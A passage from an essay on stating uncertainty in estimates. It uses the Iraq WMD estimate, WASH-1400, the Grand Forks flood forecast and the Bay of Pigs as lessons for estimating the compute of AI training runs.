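In the fourth step, the agencies raised their estimate, largely because of the truck traffic, and the earlier upper limit of 100 tons became the lower limit. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated the stockpile at 10–100 tons in 1997, and in 2000 and 2001 the agencies estimated it at 100 tons or less, based largely on materials that Iraq had failed to account for. The new estimate was that Iraq "probably" had at least 100 tons, and its upper figure of 500 tons was about what Iraq had held in 1991.

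Invented numbers can illustrate how much doubt a chain of such steps can hide. Suppose there was a 70% chance that the truck was there for chemical weapons, an 80% chance that, if so, its cargo was chemical munitions, and a 60% chance that, if it was, Iraq had made them recently. The chance that the traffic reflected new production would then be 34%, which is "unlikely" on the scale US intelligence agencies use today. The agencies wrote that they "assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" and gave no probability.

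### How the doubts dropped out

The estimate did contain warnings. In the main text, the agencies wrote that they had little specific information about the stockpile, and they explained in a footnote how they had arrived at 100–500 tons. But in the key judgements at the front, they stated flatly that Baghdad "has" chemical weapons, a sentence that appears nowhere in the main text. Two years earlier they had written "we believe". Analysts from several agencies later told the committee that "we judge" would have reflected their views more accurately.

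The estimate's separate confidence ratings made matters worse. The agencies listed Iraq's possession of chemical weapons under "high confidence" and put none of their judgements about these weapons under moderate or low. According to ODNI's history of the ratings, the agencies had not explained what the levels meant.

When the agencies admitted uncertainty, they sometimes did so in only one direction. They wrote that they were probably seeing only part of Iraq's efforts, because Iraq was hiding the rest. A reader would conclude that the truth was probably worse than the estimate. Analysts lacked the information to tell a hidden programme from a dormant one, but the agencies did not say so.

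Some analysts had doubts about the chemical section, but nobody dissented. A State Department analyst thought the 500 tons had been calculated "very poorly" but let the figure stand because "up to" 500 was plausible. The Defense Intelligence Agency accepted the sentence because it thought the wording showed enough doubt. The agency had also proposed deleting "primarily" from the judgement that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry primarily to make weapons. The word stayed, but the agency did not think the point important enough for a footnote. Each decision was defensible, but together they meant that officials received a section with no recorded disagreement.

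The errors were also correlated. A CIA analyst told the presidential commission that studied the failure that much of the agencies' confidence about chemical weapons came from their confidence about biological ones. That in turn came mostly from one informant, code-named Curveball, whom American officers had never had direct access to and whose account of mobile weapons factories proved false. The commission also found, in a passage reproduced by OnTheIssues, that analysts had misunderstood the limits of the satellite pictures. The United States had started photographing suspect sites more often, so some of the apparent increase in activity may have come from having more pictures. A compute analyst could make the same mistake by treating a rise in reported smuggling cases as a rise in smuggling, when prosecutors had only started looking harder.

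### The range at the United Nations

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. He showed a satellite picture of truck traffic, identified one vehicle as a decontamination vehicle, and said a human source had confirmed the movement of chemical weapons (Powell 2003). He then gave "our conservative estimate" of Iraq's stockpile as 100–500 tons, enough to fill 16,000 battlefield rockets.

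In the October estimate, the agencies used "conservative" only for the inputs to the lower figure. They wrote that Iraq "probably" had at least 100 tons and "possibly" as much as 500. Powell applied "conservative" to the whole range and left out "probably" and "possibly", along with the warning that the agencies had little specific information. He also pointed out that even the low end would be enough to cause mass casualties across more than 100 square miles. The range strengthened his case because the audience heard that the threat was grave at both ends.

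Powell cited four sources for his claim that Iraq had mobile biological factories. They appeared to confirm one another, but two were unreliable. The first was Curveball, whose account was later discredited. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already formally warned that another was a fabricator, but its official at the meetings to check the speech did not tell Powell's team.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had made more. The only chemical weapons the group recovered dated from before the Gulf War.

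The agencies' range of 100 to 500 tons for Iraq's stockpile misled people even though it was wide by the standards of most government figures. It missed the truth because it was based on the assumption that a stockpile existed. A range on a logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so even a very wide one cannot express doubt about that assumption. Officials needed the chance that Iraq had a stockpile at all, followed by a range for its size if it did. The specimen's range similarly leaves out the chance that the company started from another developer's model.

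A stated probability would also have given analysts a figure to revise, unlike the statement that Iraq "has" chemical weapons. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no active programmes, but many analysts put this down to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. If the analysts had estimated an 80% chance of a stockpile, and an even chance that inspectors would find it within two months if it existed, two months without a find should have cut the 80% to 67%, and another two months to 50%.

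How far politics was to blame is still in dispute. The Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the agencies to exaggerate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift from earlier assessments to the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies. In either case, better wording might not have stopped the war. The president's case did not rest only on chemical weapons, and an administration determined to invade could have cited a 60% chance of a stockpile as a reason to act. That probability would have been more useful to members of Congress, several of whom had asked for the estimate to help them decide how to vote.

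### The Reactor Safety Study

Analysts sometimes publish error bounds that are too narrow. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, which tried to calculate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. Its team, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used event trees. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the accident at its end.

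The chance that two parts both fail depends heavily on whether the failures share a cause. If two pumps each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If a single maintenance mistake always disables both, the chance is 1 in 100. When the team could not tell how closely failures were related, it often used the geometric mean of the two extremes, which here is 1 in 1,000. This is similar to choosing a correlation for the specimen estimate without any data on that correlation.

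The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary said that, with 100 reactors operating, a reactor accident was about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 or more people, at one in a million per year. The study gave its accident probabilities error bounds of a factor of five either way. The draft came out in 1974, before Congress renewed the law that limits the industry's liability for accidents, and supporters of nuclear power widely cited the comparison.

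In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the commission. It praised the event-tree method but found that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated" because of poor data, common-cause failures that the study team could not quantify, and some questionable statistics. The group could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. The group also thought the summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

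The width of the bounds matters a great deal across a whole industry. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, 100 reactors running for 30 years would have a 14% chance of at least one melt. If the true rate were five times as high, the chance would be 53%, and if it were 20 times as high, 95%. An official who trusted the factor of five would put the chance at about even at worst. Without that bound, the official could not rule out a chance of 95%.

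Too much precision did the harm here, and the summary made this worse. The team's most useful result was its ranking of accidents, which showed that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on. In March 1979, two months after the commission's statement, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The ranking might have drawn attention to stuck valves, which a wider range around the overall risk would not have done. The table of the specimen's links likewise shows an official which link to investigate.

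### The Grand Forks flood

In early 1997, after a winter of heavy snow, the National Weather Service forecast that the Red River would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. Forecasters chained together estimates of how much water the snow held, how much more snow and rain would fall, and how fast the snow would melt and the water would run into the river. They then converted the river's flow into a height, a conversion that is especially uncertain near record levels because few measurements exist to check it.

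Earlier forecasts of this kind had missed by several feet, but the service did not state that error when it forecast 49 feet. In April the river crested above 54 feet and poured over the levees. Nearly all of the city's roughly 50,000 people had to leave, and the damage cost well over a billion dollars. Roger Pielke Jr., who studied the episode in 1999, found that some people took 49 feet as the height to expect and others as the most the river could reach.

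A stated range would probably have helped more here than in any of the other cases, because the forecast went to people deciding how high to build and politics had little to do with the error. Suppose past errors implied a 90% range of six feet either way. A levee that held to 52 feet, three feet above the forecast, would then have had about a one-in-five chance of failing. With $1 billion at stake, the expected loss would have been about $200 million, enough to justify raising the levee further, moving valuables early or buying flood insurance. The city might still have run out of time or earth, but residents would have known that three feet was a thin margin.

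The officials in Grand Forks knew what a foot of water meant, so they could have used a range of water levels immediately. Few officials have a similar sense of 10^26 FLOP, so they also need to know the probability that the training run crossed the threshold.

### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In a February 1961 memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a planned landing by Cuban exiles "a fair chance" of success. They meant about 30%, but Kennedy took the phrase, which was not on Kent's chart of standard terms, for favourable odds. The chiefs added in the same sentence that even if the landing did not fully succeed at first, it could contribute to Castro's eventual fall, so a reader could conclude that the plan would do some good either way. About 1,400 exiles landed on 17 April. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured more than 1,100.

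A percentage would have prevented the misunderstanding about the odds, but it would have gone out of date when the plan changed. The chiefs had assessed a landing near the town of Trinidad. In March the planners moved it to the Bay of Pigs, which the chiefs thought less promising, and Kennedy later cancelled a planned air strike. If the chiefs had written "30%, provided the force lands at Trinidad and controls the air", each change would have been a reason to ask for a new figure. Likewise, if a compute estimate states that it assumes one company, one site and one run, policymakers have a reason to ask for a new figure when any of those assumptions changes.

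Kennedy also had political reasons to go ahead. He had inherited the plan from the previous administration and would have had to explain why he was disbanding an army of exiles that the United States had trained. A 30% chance of success should have ended the plan if he wanted better than even odds, but he might have accepted it if he believed that even a failed landing would weaken Castro.
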